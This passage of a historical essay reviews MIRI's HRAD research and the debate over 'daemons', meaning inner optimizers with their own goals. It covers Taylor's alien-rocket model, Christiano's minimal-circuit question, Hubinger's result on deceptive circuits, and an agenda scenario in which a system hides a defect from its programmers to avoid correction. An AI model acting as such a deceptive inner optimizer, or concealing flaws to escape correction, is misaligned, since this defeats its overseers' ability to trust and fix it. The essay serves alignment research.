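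Dai noticed that MIRI seemed more concerned about the upstream kind, which was the only kind that Yudkowsky's Arbital article discussed. Christiano answered that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. For instance, the daemon in Yudkowsky's story about RAM at first wants something that correlates with free memory. If it later realizes that the AGI discards subprograms that use too much memory, it might free up memory to survive. Christiano thought that without this second step, it was hard to be so pessimistic about simply testing in more situations.

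### The rocket designer

A downstream daemon is useful to the system around it only if it can do something the rest of the system can't. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, posted on 11 February, Taylor (2017) asked how an ideal agent could ever contain such a daemon.

Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may well supply a design that works, because they want the rocket to carry robots that serve the aliens' values. The agent might reasonably expect a better rocket from the aliens than it could design itself. Taylor finds it strange that thinking about aliens who are thinking about rockets would work better than thinking about rockets.

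In her toy model, a rocket design is a string of bits, and it is successful if its hash begins with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find an input with a particular sort of output is to keep trying. A random string succeeds with probability 2^−100, so finding a successful one takes about 10^30 attempts, although checking one is quick. The first bit of the design itself determines whether it is treacherous. The agent would like a design that is successful and harmless, but prefers a treacherous rocket that flies to no working rocket.

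At the start, the aliens know two successful designs, one harmless and one treacherous, and the agent knows neither. The aliens send the treacherous design. The agent checks the hash, finds that the design works, and uses it because it has no other. The agent isn't deceived in the ordinary sense, since it can read the first bit.

If the agent knew what the aliens know, it would choose the harmless design and ignore their message. The agent is simulating the aliens, so whatever they know must be somewhere in its own computation. Taylor concludes that an ideal agent should in principle be able to learn all of it. The aliens would then have nothing to offer that the agent didn't already have, and no way to manipulate it. She credits Christiano with most of the reasoning.

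Logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, falls short of this ideal. It treats probabilities as market prices. A trading strategy may encode a mathematical fact before the prices reflect it, and the prices come to reflect it only through that strategy's trades. These trades are like the aliens' messages. Taylor thought it might be possible to design an algorithm that takes account of every fact computed while it runs. The main obstacle would arise if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to learn certain facts unrelated to those agents, and there were no way to use the agents' thoughts directly. She called this possibility an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis.

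One commenter suggested how a less than ideal agent could get stuck. Suppose it understands one method, which takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, but not another, which takes n² steps and has a small, unknown bias. For n = 50, the first takes about a million billion steps and the second takes 2,500. The agent might have to use the faster method and treat it as a possibly hostile adviser. Taylor's conclusion still holds in principle, because the computation contains all the facts. But extracting them might take as long as running the slow method, and every real agent has limited time.

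### An immune system

On 23 February, after talking with colleagues and with Christiano, Taylor published a second post that qualified the first. She now thought her conclusion probably held in some cases but not in general, and that even a maximally efficient agent would have daemons. The agent would have to spend part of its resources defending itself against them, as an animal does on its immune system.

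Taylor pictures an agent as a tree. The main goal is at the top, with subagents pursuing subgoals below it and further subagents below them. A goal may get corrupted at any level, which produces a daemon. But she argues that at least one defence must be compatible with maximal efficiency. Daemons that take over an agent will need defences too, or their own daemons will take over from them. Unless these takeovers continue forever, they end with an agent whose defences work.

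Taylor used whales as an analogy. Cancer can take over a whale, but a whale-sized tumour can't gather food, and if it could, it would need some protection against cancers of its own. Any animal that lives as whales do has to spend resources on such protection, so cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage compared with similar animals that have other goals. Taylor admitted that the argument was not very formal. It also offers little reassurance to someone building an AI, because the agent with working defences that eventually emerges might not share the builder's goals.

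An agent may also have the wrong defences. Suppose it cares only about what happens in an idealized computer but runs on real hardware. It would protect itself against whatever could go wrong in the idealized computer, but a subagent could get around these defences with a row hammer attack, which changes bits in some memory chips by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

Security overhead might also compound from level to level. Taylor asked what would happen if the world spent 10% more on security against nations, each nation 10% more against its cities, each city 10% more against individuals, and so on down to the organelles inside cells. Total spending on security would rise by far more than 10%. In a simple model where each level multiplies the resources needed for all the work beneath it by 1.1, ten levels multiply them by about 2.6 and twenty by about 6.7. If more complex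 agents have more levels, no fixed factor bounds the overhead for all agents. Taylor wasn't sure how realistic this was, but she thought its plausibility alone would be an obstacle to a formal analysis of alignment.

In a later comment, Christiano considered the case of "daemons all the way down". A sophisticated agent with the sort of values that daemons tend to have might not mind this very much. It would lose when its own daemons took over, but on average agents like it would gain as much by taking over others. An agent with human values would get no such compensation and would have to spend resources on defences. Christiano thought that if this overhead grew with complexity, the orthogonality thesis would probably be false, because efficient agents would all end up serving whatever mix of values efficient daemons have. He considered this the most likely way for the thesis to fail. He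 also thought the overhead was quite unlikely to be large enough to make the problem unrecoverable, though it would rule out a proof that an aligned agent can be as efficient as any other in the long run.

### The smallest circuit

Solomonoff induction ignores how much computation a program uses. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano went to the opposite extreme and asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates, such as a gate that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Each gate runs only once per answer, so the number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does. The smallest circuit therefore has no spare computation for simulating a civilization.

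Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain a daemon. Suppose a circuit contains a reasoner with goals of its own, which considers whether to predict well and concludes that it should. Someone could remove this reasoning and hard-code its conclusion. The new circuit would solve the problem equally well with fewer gates, so the original can't have been the smallest. The new circuit could also never decide to stop predicting well.

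One way to turn this into a proof would be to find a procedure that converts any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that does the same job. But the circuit might be obfuscated, with the gates that compute whether to predict well so thoroughly mixed with the gates that make the predictions that no efficient procedure could separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, which is all the claim requires. A proof would then have to show that it exists without an efficient way of finding it, which rules out most of the obvious strategies.

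Christiano saw a more serious difficulty, which was that nobody could state the claim precisely. Some problems have agents built into them. If the task is to predict a person's moves in a game, even the smallest good circuit may have to reproduce that person's planning. Or suppose the task is to imitate an agent whose output is random 5% of the time. The smallest circuit won't include gates to copy the noise, so it will pursue the agent's goals better than the agent does. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude such problems, and he thought his question was really about downstream daemons.

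In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019), research done at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, Hubinger answered that the smallest circuit for some tasks may be deceptive, meaning that it may behave well only because doing so serves a different goal. The smallest circuit for a wide range of tasks may not have room to store a solution to each. It might instead contain a search that finds solutions when they are needed, and what the search finds could be deceptive. Hubinger showed how to use such a case, if one exists, to construct a task whose smallest circuit is itself deceptive.

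How much this proves depends on whether such a case exists. One commenter noticed that the proof would work for any property of circuits, not just deception. So it shows that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't remove deception that is already present, but it doesn't show that deception is likely to be there. Later critics also argued that search isn't the most efficient way to do most modern tasks. For simple chess endgames, an efficient program might store the answers to the common ones and compute only the rest. Gradient descent also doesn't look for the smallest circuit, because the amount of computation a network does is usually fixed before training begins.

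Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, though he had hoped for a different answer to his question. He then asked whether the search for small circuits itself causes the deception, or whether the cause is always something else, such as learning inside the circuit. If it is always something else, penalizing computation might still give developers some protection, provided that the penalty also applies to any learning inside the network.

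## The argument from inner reasoners to agent theory

In early 2017, Taylor set out the motives for HRAD, drawing on a conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a later one with Soares. MIRI called these motives the "key motivations" for the research, but Taylor said only that she wanted to clarify her understanding of some of them. Her argument doesn't use the word "daemon", but it depends on inner reasoners with goals of their own.

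### Reasoning that designers understand and reasoning that they don't

Taylor calls reasoning *top-level* if a system does it in a way its designers understand, for example by running a well-known search algorithm. She calls reasoning *subsystem* if the top level produces it and the designers, by default, don't understand it as an algorithm. She gives four cases.

One example is AlphaGo, AI company DeepMind's Go program, which had just won 60 games in a row against top professionals. Its top level includes Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and concentrates on the promising ones. It also includes gradient descent and self-play, in which the program improves by playing against itself. The subsystem reasoning is whatever happens inside the policy network, which may itself make some predictions about where a move leads.

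Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future score a player can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the algorithm moves the network's estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the number of points the player just won, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ is slightly less than 1, so that later points count for less. Suppose an action wins 1 point, the best estimate in the new situation is 10, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and if the network had estimated 8, gradient descent raises the estimate. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

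The designers understand all of this, but they don't know how the network arrives at its estimates. It might use some kind of look-ahead, or it might not. As Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* points out, a system that learns to play the video game Pong may have no explicit model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and may just repeat what won before. A network can therefore predict future score well without doing any consequentialist reasoning.

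Solomonoff induction weighs programs at the top level, and civilizations inside some of those programs do the subsystem reasoning. Taylor expects these civilizations to use something like naturalized induction, which treats the reasoner as part of the world it predicts, and updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. HRAD researchers were trying to work out these kinds of ideas, so the civilizations would reason better than the algorithm that contains them.

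Taylor's remaining case is an imaginary system that learns video games by genetic selection. It keeps encodings of policies that score well and combines them to make new policies. The top level is the selection process, and the subsystem reasoning is what the policies do when they play. Taylor describes this reasoning as something like predicting the consequences of actions.

Taylor thinks that with enough computation, opaque reasoners would probably come to dominate both Solomonoff induction and genetic selection. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the genetic system is hypothetical. AlphaGo was a real program, and Taylor says its tree search and self-play explain most of its performance. One commenter asked for more specific examples, including toy examples of superintelligent agents failing, and the reply was that Solomonoff induction already seemed to be one. So the best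 evidence at the time that subsystems could take over came from idealized cases, and AlphaGo, the most impressive real program, was evidence against it.

Taylor's distinction depends on what people understand, and only loosely on where in the machine the reasoning happens. If researchers learned to read the algorithm inside AlphaGo's policy network, its reasoning would be about as transparent as the tree search, even though it came from training. Developers can therefore avoid opaque reasoners either by building AI from parts they already understand, which HRAD was meant to make possible, or by learning to understand the parts that training produces.

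### The five steps

Taylor's summary of MIRI's main concern uses the idea of a pivotal act, which is an action with AI that would decisively reduce the danger from later, unsafe AI. In slightly different words, the summary goes as follows:

1. The first AI systems that can carry out a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. On the default path of AI development, this reasoning won't be at the top level.
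3. Therefore, on the default path, these systems will do it in their subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't fit human interests.
5. Therefore the default path leads to very capable AI systems with goals that don't fit human interests, and so to catastrophe.

"Good" here means roughly as good as people. People carry out plans that take years, make predictions about systems that contain other people, and acquire skills and money because these will be useful later. AI systems in 2017 couldn't do this.

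Claims 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are inferences. In a comment on all five, Cotton-Barratt called the inference that the reasoning must be in subsystems a logical entailment. It is nearly one, but it needs the further assumption that the subsystem could do the planning alone. Good reasoning could also come from the two levels working together. AlphaGo's network plays much better with the search than without it, and the search relies on the network to choose which moves to explore. If a future system planned well only as a combination like this, no subsystem would be a good planner by itself, and it would be unclear what the random goal belonged to.

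Cotton-Barratt objected to the final inference. The earlier steps establish that the systems have bad goals, and he noted that the "therefore" adds the assumption that bad goals lead to catastrophe. He thought this quite likely for extremely powerful systems but less likely for systems of modest power. Taylor replied that any system capable of a pivotal act would have to be extremely powerful.

Cotton-Barratt saw some merit in this, but he had two further doubts. Acts that stabilize the world might become possible before acts that destroy it. And there might never be a single system capable of a pivotal act, only several that could achieve one together. If each had a different bad goal, he didn't think catastrophe would necessarily follow, though he wasn't comfortable with the prospect. Taylor agreed that the case of many systems is messier. She wrote that pivotal acts mostly make sense if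 one project pulls far ahead of the rest, and that otherwise one of the main worries is that AI systems with goals unlike ours will find a way to cooperate. So the argument is valid up to its conclusion about bad goals, but it needs an added premise about power to conclude that catastrophe follows.

### How plausible are the premises?

Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the premise that a pivotal act requires good consequentialist reasoning. He expected that the first systems capable of a pivotal act would reason well only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, in some sense considers the consequences of its moves but has no conception of consequences in the physical world. He therefore thought that limiting a system's domain was a promising approach, though he remained concerned that misbehaviour in a broad enough domain could cause large problems.

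Taylor was somewhat sceptical of this premise too. She preferred to think about it in terms of competition, asking how much of an advantage general consequentialist reasoning gives an AI project, and how much of an advantage careful projects will have over careless ones, for instance because they have more money. This makes the premise a matter of degree. A system without general planning might be capable of a pivotal act but still come too late, because a less careful project had already built a capable system that plans.

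Another commenter asked why the argument needed the premise, since the later steps seemed to work just as well for an AI that reasoned badly. The commenter added that people and AI working together would be consequentialist as a group, because they would have to pick out a pivotal act from all the things they could do. The commenter suggested that the argument might apply to the whole group, with "top-level" meaning transparent to the humans in it. This extension seems weaker than the original, because if the humans do the planning, the group's goal comes from them and there is no reason to think it's random. A badly reasoning AI could still do harm, but a theory of good reasoning would be less useful for understanding it, so dropping the premise would weaken the case for HRAD.

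Taylor's main evidence that good reasoning won't be at the top level by default is that nobody has a theory of it. Researchers were still confused about logical uncertainty, for example, and she didn't expect the theories to appear without a concerted effort, since theory usually lags behind practice. But AlphaGo suggests that engineers can sometimes succeed without a theory. The winner from a given Go position under perfect play is a mathematical fact that would take far too much computation to determine. Tree search still makes good guesses about it, and so handles a small part of logical uncertainty without a general theory. Future algorithms might handle larger parts in a similar way, and engineers might understand them about as well as they understand tree search.

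Taylor reported a strong intuition at MIRI that this wouldn't happen, but said she was somewhat confused about the details and could see it both ways. Cotton-Barratt could think of stories supporting either view, but found none of them compelling. This is rather weak support for a premise that the rest of the argument depends on.

Cotton-Barratt had mixed intuitions about the random-goals premise. He was inclined to think selection would constrain a subsystem's goal considerably, often to something reasonable, but the example of Solomonoff induction had surprised him and made him less sure. Taylor thought selection constrains goals very little, because agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to perform well during selection.

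One version of the warehouse network from the earlier example might have the ultimate goal of filling a conveyor belt, another of getting as much memory as possible, and a third of making more copies of itself. If each of them infers that developers discard networks that ship too few parcels, all three will ship parcels. They will get the same score, so training can't use the score to select one goal over the others.

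This reasoning fits what Christiano called downstream daemons, which perform well in order to get something else later, better than it fits upstream daemons. If a network's goal is a full belt because a full belt usually led to shipped parcels, training did constrain that goal, though perhaps not tightly enough. Taylor's wording allows for both kinds, since she says the goal is random only "in some sense". She also thought it plausible, though unlikely, that an agent's goals would end up aligned with a task if its reproductive success depended directly on how well it did the task. Neither Christiano nor Taylor had experiments on trained networks to go by.

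### Four possible responses

If all the premises are true, the default path is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that anyone should study decision theory. Taylor herself lists four possible paths to aligned AI, and HRAD belongs to only one of them.

People could keep the consequentialist reasoning for themselves and use AI as a tool. This means rejecting the premise that a pivotal act requires an AI that plans well. *Implicit consequentialism* describes an ideal version of such a tool, a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do. The machine adds no new goals, because all of its consequentialism comes from the user. But the piece acknowledges that the machine may still be optimizing internally, so the worry about inner reasoners still applies inside the machine.

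Taylor's own concern about tools is that they might be much less effective than a planning AI with the same computing power. They could require a lot of human labour, and people would plan less well than a superintelligent machine. The approach might still work if most important tasks don't need much general planning, or if countries and companies coordinate so that the less efficient option isn't outcompeted. She was unsure where to place "task AGI", a general system that people use for limited jobs. Ideally, its designers would need to understand fewer aspects of good reasoning, and its subsystems would be too small to develop such reasoning independently.

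Another response is to hope that the top level stays dominant, as it seemed to in AlphaGo. Researchers would then still need to direct top-level reasoning at the right objective, for example by finding ways to avoid harmful side effects and to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Taylor and colleagues had surveyed problems like these in MIRI's machine-learning agenda. Taylor notes that such work is useful on every path, because someone always has to specify the goals. HRAD therefore can't solve the whole alignment problem even if it succeeds.

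The HRAD response is to work out the core of good consequentialist reasoning and make sure that people develop AI on that basis. Taylor's list of research topics for this approach is similar to Soares and Fallenstein's, but adds "multi-level models", which would presumably let a system think about a chair both as a chair and as a collection of atoms.

In an earlier post about the disagreement between MIRI and Christiano, Taylor used minimax, an idealized way to play chess that Shannon described, as an example of the kind of result MIRI wanted. In principle, someone could have discovered minimax by observing how people think when they play. If a program approximates it, we can explain the program's moves as reasoning we could do ourselves. MIRI's researchers wanted an explanation like this for intelligence in general, and were suspicious of calling an AI aligned without one. They also thought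 mainstream research would be slow to provide it. For example, training a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true moves the puzzle of logical uncertainty into the network without helping anyone understand it.

The last response, which was Christiano's programme, is to accept that the good reasoning will be inside a messy system and try to align it anyway. He wanted a way to turn any AI capability into an aligned capability of about equal power, since safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI themselves. Part of his plan was for people to check a small fraction of a system's decisions thoroughly. A person might spend a day on a decision that took the AI one second. If people check one decision in a million, this averages less than a tenth of a second of human work per decision. The person can also use other AI systems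 to help with the checking, which would let people oversee harder and harder tasks.

### Building one system or understanding them all

Taylor suspected that if Christiano's plan was doomed, it was because finding one good AI system is far easier than making arbitrary bad ones good. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, draw a similar line between two ambitions for HRAD itself. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how an advanced AI system x will act. Someone who wants to build an agent from the ground up needs a theory that makes this true of at least one system:

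∃x P(x).

Someone who wants to predict whatever AI other people build needs it to be true of every system, including opaque neural networks:

∀x P(x).

The response that Taylor assigns to HRAD is more believable because it needs only the weaker claim. The response is that systems built by machine learning are dangerous because they will contain reasoners nobody understands, so people should build AI in some other way. This is a limited answer to the relevance critique because it doesn't show that HRAD would help to align those systems. A critic who is confident that deep learning will come first can accept the warning and still think HRAD is the wrong research to address it.

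### What the case for HRAD still needs

Recommending HRAD over the alternatives requires several premises beyond the five steps. The most basic is that good reasoning has a simple core. Taylor described this as the main hope of the research and said that MIRI's intuition about it needed a lot of clarification.

Soares corrected her on the role it plays. He did think good consequentialist reasoning has low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning a short program could describe it. But he wasn't arguing that designers must understand this core to build a highly capable AI. If he believed that, he wrote, he would be "less worried by a decent margin". In that case, nobody could build a dangerous AI without first acquiring much of the understanding needed to make it safe. He worried, as in the 2014 agenda, that people could build such an AI without understanding the core and then find it much harder to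 align. Understanding it would help designers put the important reasoning in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

Taylor answered that she had meant only that the core must appear somewhere in any highly capable system, whether or not its designers understand it. Soares found this pretty plausible, at least for designs that people could come up with, but he wasn't very confident, and his argument didn't depend on it. Taylor also offered a weaker version, in which designers need to understand the core to understand the system's behaviour at a high level. Soares said this didn't address his concern either.

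Soares's position is easier to defend than the one he was correcting, since it still holds if trained networks turn out to reason in some untidy way. But if trained networks don't contain the core, knowing the core won't help anyone interpret them, and HRAD can help only by changing how people build AI. Taylor's version would give the theory some use even for a network that nobody designed with it, because researchers would at least know what to look for.

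A commenter who said the post had made HRAD much clearer was quite confident that subsystems would be smarter than the top level because of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that learns how to learn. But the commenter expected such a subsystem to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. In the commenter's view, it would outperform the top level because it could improve AI algorithms quickly, and it might even "hack itself to death" for lack of good reasoning above it. Someone who thinks this can take inner reasoners very seriously and still expect little from a theory of ideal agents. The disagreement over a simple core is therefore separate from the one over daemons, and MIRI needed to be right about both.

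Even if there is a core, theorists have to find it in time, which depends partly on choosing the right topics. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had yet argued cleanly that decision theory and the rest of MIRI's list were the right way to study good reasoning. Someone could instead think about how to train reinforcement learners that plan with an explicit model of the world. She thought the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. She had confirmed some of the broader intuitions behind the approach with Soares, such as the idea that something can look messy because nobody has yet found the simple principles behind it. That idea is a reason to look for principles, but not a way to tell which problems will lead to them.

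Developers would then have to use the theory, which they are unlikely to do if it produces weaker AI than ordinary training does. In a comment on Taylor's earlier post, Wei Dai argued that an AI aligned with complicated human values would be more complex than one with a simple goal, and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure. He thought efficient aligned systems almost certainly could exist, but would probably take much more time and money to build. MIRI's path needs either a large advantage from understanding the core or some way to hold back everyone who doesn't use the theory.

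Finally, a system built on the theory must not produce rival reasoners. Understanding the top level isn't enough to ensure this. Solomonoff induction follows a rule that fits on one line, yet in Taylor's example opaque reasoners come to dominate it. The top level would also have to reason well enough that nothing inside the system could beat it, or include defences against anything that could, such as the immune system in Taylor's later post. The 2014 agenda had no separate topic for this problem within HRAD, but Rice and Manheim's later list of HRAD topics includes "subsystem alignment".

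## MIRI's answers to its critics in 2017 and 2018

In the two years after the February 2017 newsletter, MIRI's staff defended HRAD several more times, mostly by arguing that people need to understand reasoning in general before they can build advanced AI safely. They relied less on the argument about daemons. In the newsletter's only sentence about Taylor's post, MIRI wrote that it gave "the key motivations" for HRAD, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that MIRI did this research because of daemons.

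### Daemons as a research priority

Concern about daemons did affect what MIRI worked on. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Taylor and colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat had recently been studying how procedures like Solomonoff induction can give rise to misaligned subagents, and whether other methods of induction could avoid this. MIRI described the problem as a fairly new priority that didn't fit well into any category of its 2014 agenda.

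MIRI's senior staff had also come to expect AGI sooner, and were giving more weight to scenarios in which it resembles present-day machine learning. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought HRAD least likely to help in those scenarios, so the relevance critique became more pressing.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives daemons a larger role. It lists "orienting toward the subsystem alignment problem at all" among the more significant changes in the year's research. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of a system from working against the whole. MIRI traced its interest to Yudkowsky's article on daemons, Christiano's argument about the universal prior, and a post by Taylor on the difficulty of making induction safe. By then, Garrabrant had reorganized HRAD into four categories, including subsystem alignment. MIRI graded its public progress in the other three on a scale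 from 1 to 5, giving decision theory a 3, world-models a 2, and the problem of trusting successors and other delegates a 4, but it did not grade subsystem alignment.

### The machine-learning agenda

MIRI had already tried to answer the relevance critique more directly by studying machine-learning systems themselves, which was the purpose of the 2016 agenda that Taylor led. Taylor's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* started from the premise that future AGI may share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. A comment from MIRI's side in *MIRI update and fundraising case* called this scenario relatively pessimistic, because there might be little time left for alignment research and the technology might be hardly more principled than deep learning.

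In MIRI's 2016 question session, *Ask MIRI anything AMA*, Taylor described three ways to work on alignment before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like. Researchers can assume some powerful technology, such as reinforcement learning, and ask how to use it safely without knowing how it works inside. They can concentrate on the types of AI that look most promising. Or they can think about how good reasoning works, formalize parts of it, and design algorithms accordingly. MIRI was doing all three, so its staff did not have to believe HRAD was the only useful approach.

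Taylor and colleagues listed eight research topics:

- noticing when the training data leave a question open, and asking a person;
- imitating people on difficult tasks;
- helping an overseer to judge the system's actions;
- pursuing goals about the world itself, as opposed to goals about sensor readings;
- learning concepts that leave out strange borderline cases;
- avoiding large side effects;
- stopping once a task is done well enough;
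- removing the usual incentives to deceive people and compete for resources.

None of the eight topics is about optimizers that arise inside a trained system. The closest is probably ambiguous data, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with an old parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does well because the Soviet tanks were all photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to classify the pictures by brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and request clarification. This network has learned the wrong rule, but it isn't a worrying kind of daemon because it doesn't plan.

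The agenda does discuss deception. A capable system might realize that its objective has a defect and that its programmers would correct the defect if they knew. It would then have a reason to hide the defect, because it would be unlikely to achieve its current objective after being given a different one. But the system in this scenario is pursuing the objective that people gave it. A daemon would be hiding a goal that nobody gave it, and giving the system a perfect objective wouldn't remove that danger. The agenda therefore deals mainly with what Hubinger and colleagues later called outer alignment.

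MIRI reduced this work in 2017. It says that it still considered the problems highly important but had found them less obviously tractable than its other research. It also says that the researchers working on them had moved on to other projects on good terms. Taylor said this was because the problems were very hard. She had included them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to make progress. It was also unclear what would count as a solution, such as what theorem would show that a system's goals concern the world and not its sensors. Although she was officially in charge of the agenda, she had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction.

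This helps to explain why MIRI kept returning to HRAD, where good results are easier to recognize. But the tractability of the work doesn't answer the critics, who denied that theorems about ideal reasoners would help and had never denied that MIRI could prove them.

### Dewey's assessment

Dewey published *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* in July 2017, five months after the newsletter. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed arguments for HRAD, but found that these were not very persuasive and didn't capture MIRI's views well. He fell back on a "basic case", which he thought the most compelling and the most consistent with his conversations:

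1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, developers will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Therefore, without such a description, developers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and they should start by getting one.

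This case is about the value of fundamental understanding for avoiding problems that nobody has thought of. Dewey emphasizes that it doesn't depend on any specific way AI might fail, so daemons, which are one such way, aren't part of it. Their absence is fairly strong evidence about what MIRI's researchers emphasized in private, since Dewey had been talking to them for about five years and MIRI had recently drawn attention to Taylor's post.

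He agreed with much of the case, including the claim that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. His main doubt was whether HRAD's formal descriptions would apply to early advanced AI, and he put the probability that they would at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for how an AI system reasons had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. The closest existing work was on Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He granted that one might in theory describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but doubted that the description would help anyone understand how the network works or might fail.

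Dewey also noticed that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He thought this might be because MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unusual way. MIRI's work on decision theory had few advocates among philosophers too, yet he was fairly sure it was a significant step forward for philosophy. But he knew a few philosophers who had evaluated that work seriously, whereas the AI researchers who had looked closely at HRAD were mostly unimpressed.

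Because of these two doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because people would do other research, and he was about 75% confident that some of it was more promising.

Dewey's alternative was "learning to reason from humans", which he based largely on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. In the warehouse example, they would train the network on how a good manager thinks through a day's orders and have people judge each step of its plans, instead of scoring it by parcels per hour. Dewey argued that a system like this could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It also wouldn't need to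 understand human wishes perfectly, because even a vague understanding is enough to tell that people don't want to be killed.

This argument depends on people being able to become confident that the system really is learning to reason in approved ways, and daemons are a reason to think that this is difficult. A network that has learned to write out a manager's reasoning might choose its actions by other reasoning that it doesn't write out. A downstream daemon in the network would produce the steps that people approve of for as long as that was useful. Dewey didn't discuss this possibility in those terms, but he came close when he explained why he wasn't more than 75% confident. He thought some parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary for reliability, and his two examples were logical uncertainty and "benign universal priors", meaning a theory of induction without the problem that Christiano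 had found in Solomonoff induction. Dewey thought it unlikely that learning from humans would need such a theory, but this was one of the main ways he could see HRAD becoming indispensable.

He still favoured supporting some HRAD work, because a 10% chance of significant help was worth something, few others would fund or do it, and he respected the people at MIRI who disagreed with him. He thought MIRI was about the right size for the purpose.

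### What Soares emphasized

Soares replied publicly in the comments. He called the basic case a decent summary of why MIRI gave HRAD priority, and didn't try to replace it with Taylor's argument, but he wanted to change the third step. He claimed that many mistakes that seem small early in the design process make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He didn't think that minor mistakes usually lead to catastrophe, or expect that AGI code would have to be free of bugs.

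Soares compared them to a decision from the early 1970s about the programming language C. A program needs a way to find where a piece of text ends. C stores the word "cat" as three letters followed by a zero, and programs read until they reach the zero. The alternative is to store the length first, as in 3, c, a, t. The choice looked trivial, but if the zero is missing, a program reads on into memory that holds something else, and attackers can exploit this. He noted that C's choice was still a major source of security holes decades later.

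The comparison is about designers who made a choice without foreseeing its consequences. It is a good argument for thinking about foundations early, but it fits a system that people design piece by piece better than a neural network, whose workings come from training and whose format for storing any plans it may have was chosen by nobody.

Soares also thought the most likely ways for a safety-conscious team to fail were that it would not build AGI at all, or that it would find its system was plainly misaligned and be unable to correct it in a reasonable amount of time. In the downstream daemon scenario, by contrast, the developers see nothing wrong until it is too late. He didn't rule that scenario out, but he would have warned such a team about the other failures first.

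Soares came closest to discussing daemons when he explained why MIRI worked on logical uncertainty. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with facts it hasn't had time to work out, and he expected that understanding this reasoning would be important for ensuring that "the optimization processes inside the system" are aligned with what its operators want. He didn't have in mind a particular accident that would happen if developers lacked this understanding. The quoted phrase covers daemons, but it also covers search algorithms that programmers write on purpose, like the tree search in AlphaGo. Soares didn't say which he meant, and his argument for understanding such processes applies to both.

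Dewey was puzzled that research on logical uncertainty seemed to have no particular failure in view, since Soares had said that MIRI often focused on categories of failure that are easy to foresee. He asked which failures HRAD was supposed to address. A follow-up from MIRI's side gave three examples: a system might steer towards extreme solutions, optimize a function that correlates with the intended one only while the system is weak, or have an incentive to mislead its programmers. MIRI expected HRAD to help with many such failures in a general way, without a simple match between each open problem and each failure.

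The failed correlation closely resembles Yudkowsky's daemon, whose goal is something correlated with free memory. But a badly chosen objective can fail in the same way, as when the warehouse robots throw parcels down a chute. The incentive to mislead is just as ambiguous, since the 2016 agenda had derived it from a badly chosen objective alone. In this exchange, MIRI kept to the argument that basic theory tends to be useful, and cited the value of Bayesian ideas in machine learning as a precedent. It could have argued instead that training may produce an optimizer with a goal of its own, and that this possibility makes a theory of agents relevant to machine learning.

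A commenter suggested a more modest role for such theory. When several processes change the same data at once, programmers easily make mistakes, such as leaving two processes waiting for each other forever. Temporal logic lets them state precise requirements, for instance that a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it. This makes one sort of mistake easier to avoid, though it doesn't help them write the rest of the program. HRAD might similarly provide precise requirements for part of an AI system. The comparison works only if developers can check the system against the requirements, which nobody knew how to do for a large neural network.

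In the same discussion, Dewey proposed a more informative test. He pointed out that AlphaGo is all about logical uncertainty, so perhaps HRAD could help explain how such a system might fail. If HRAD had done so, that would have been direct evidence against the relevance critique, regardless of one's view of daemons.

### A bridge that led away from decision theory

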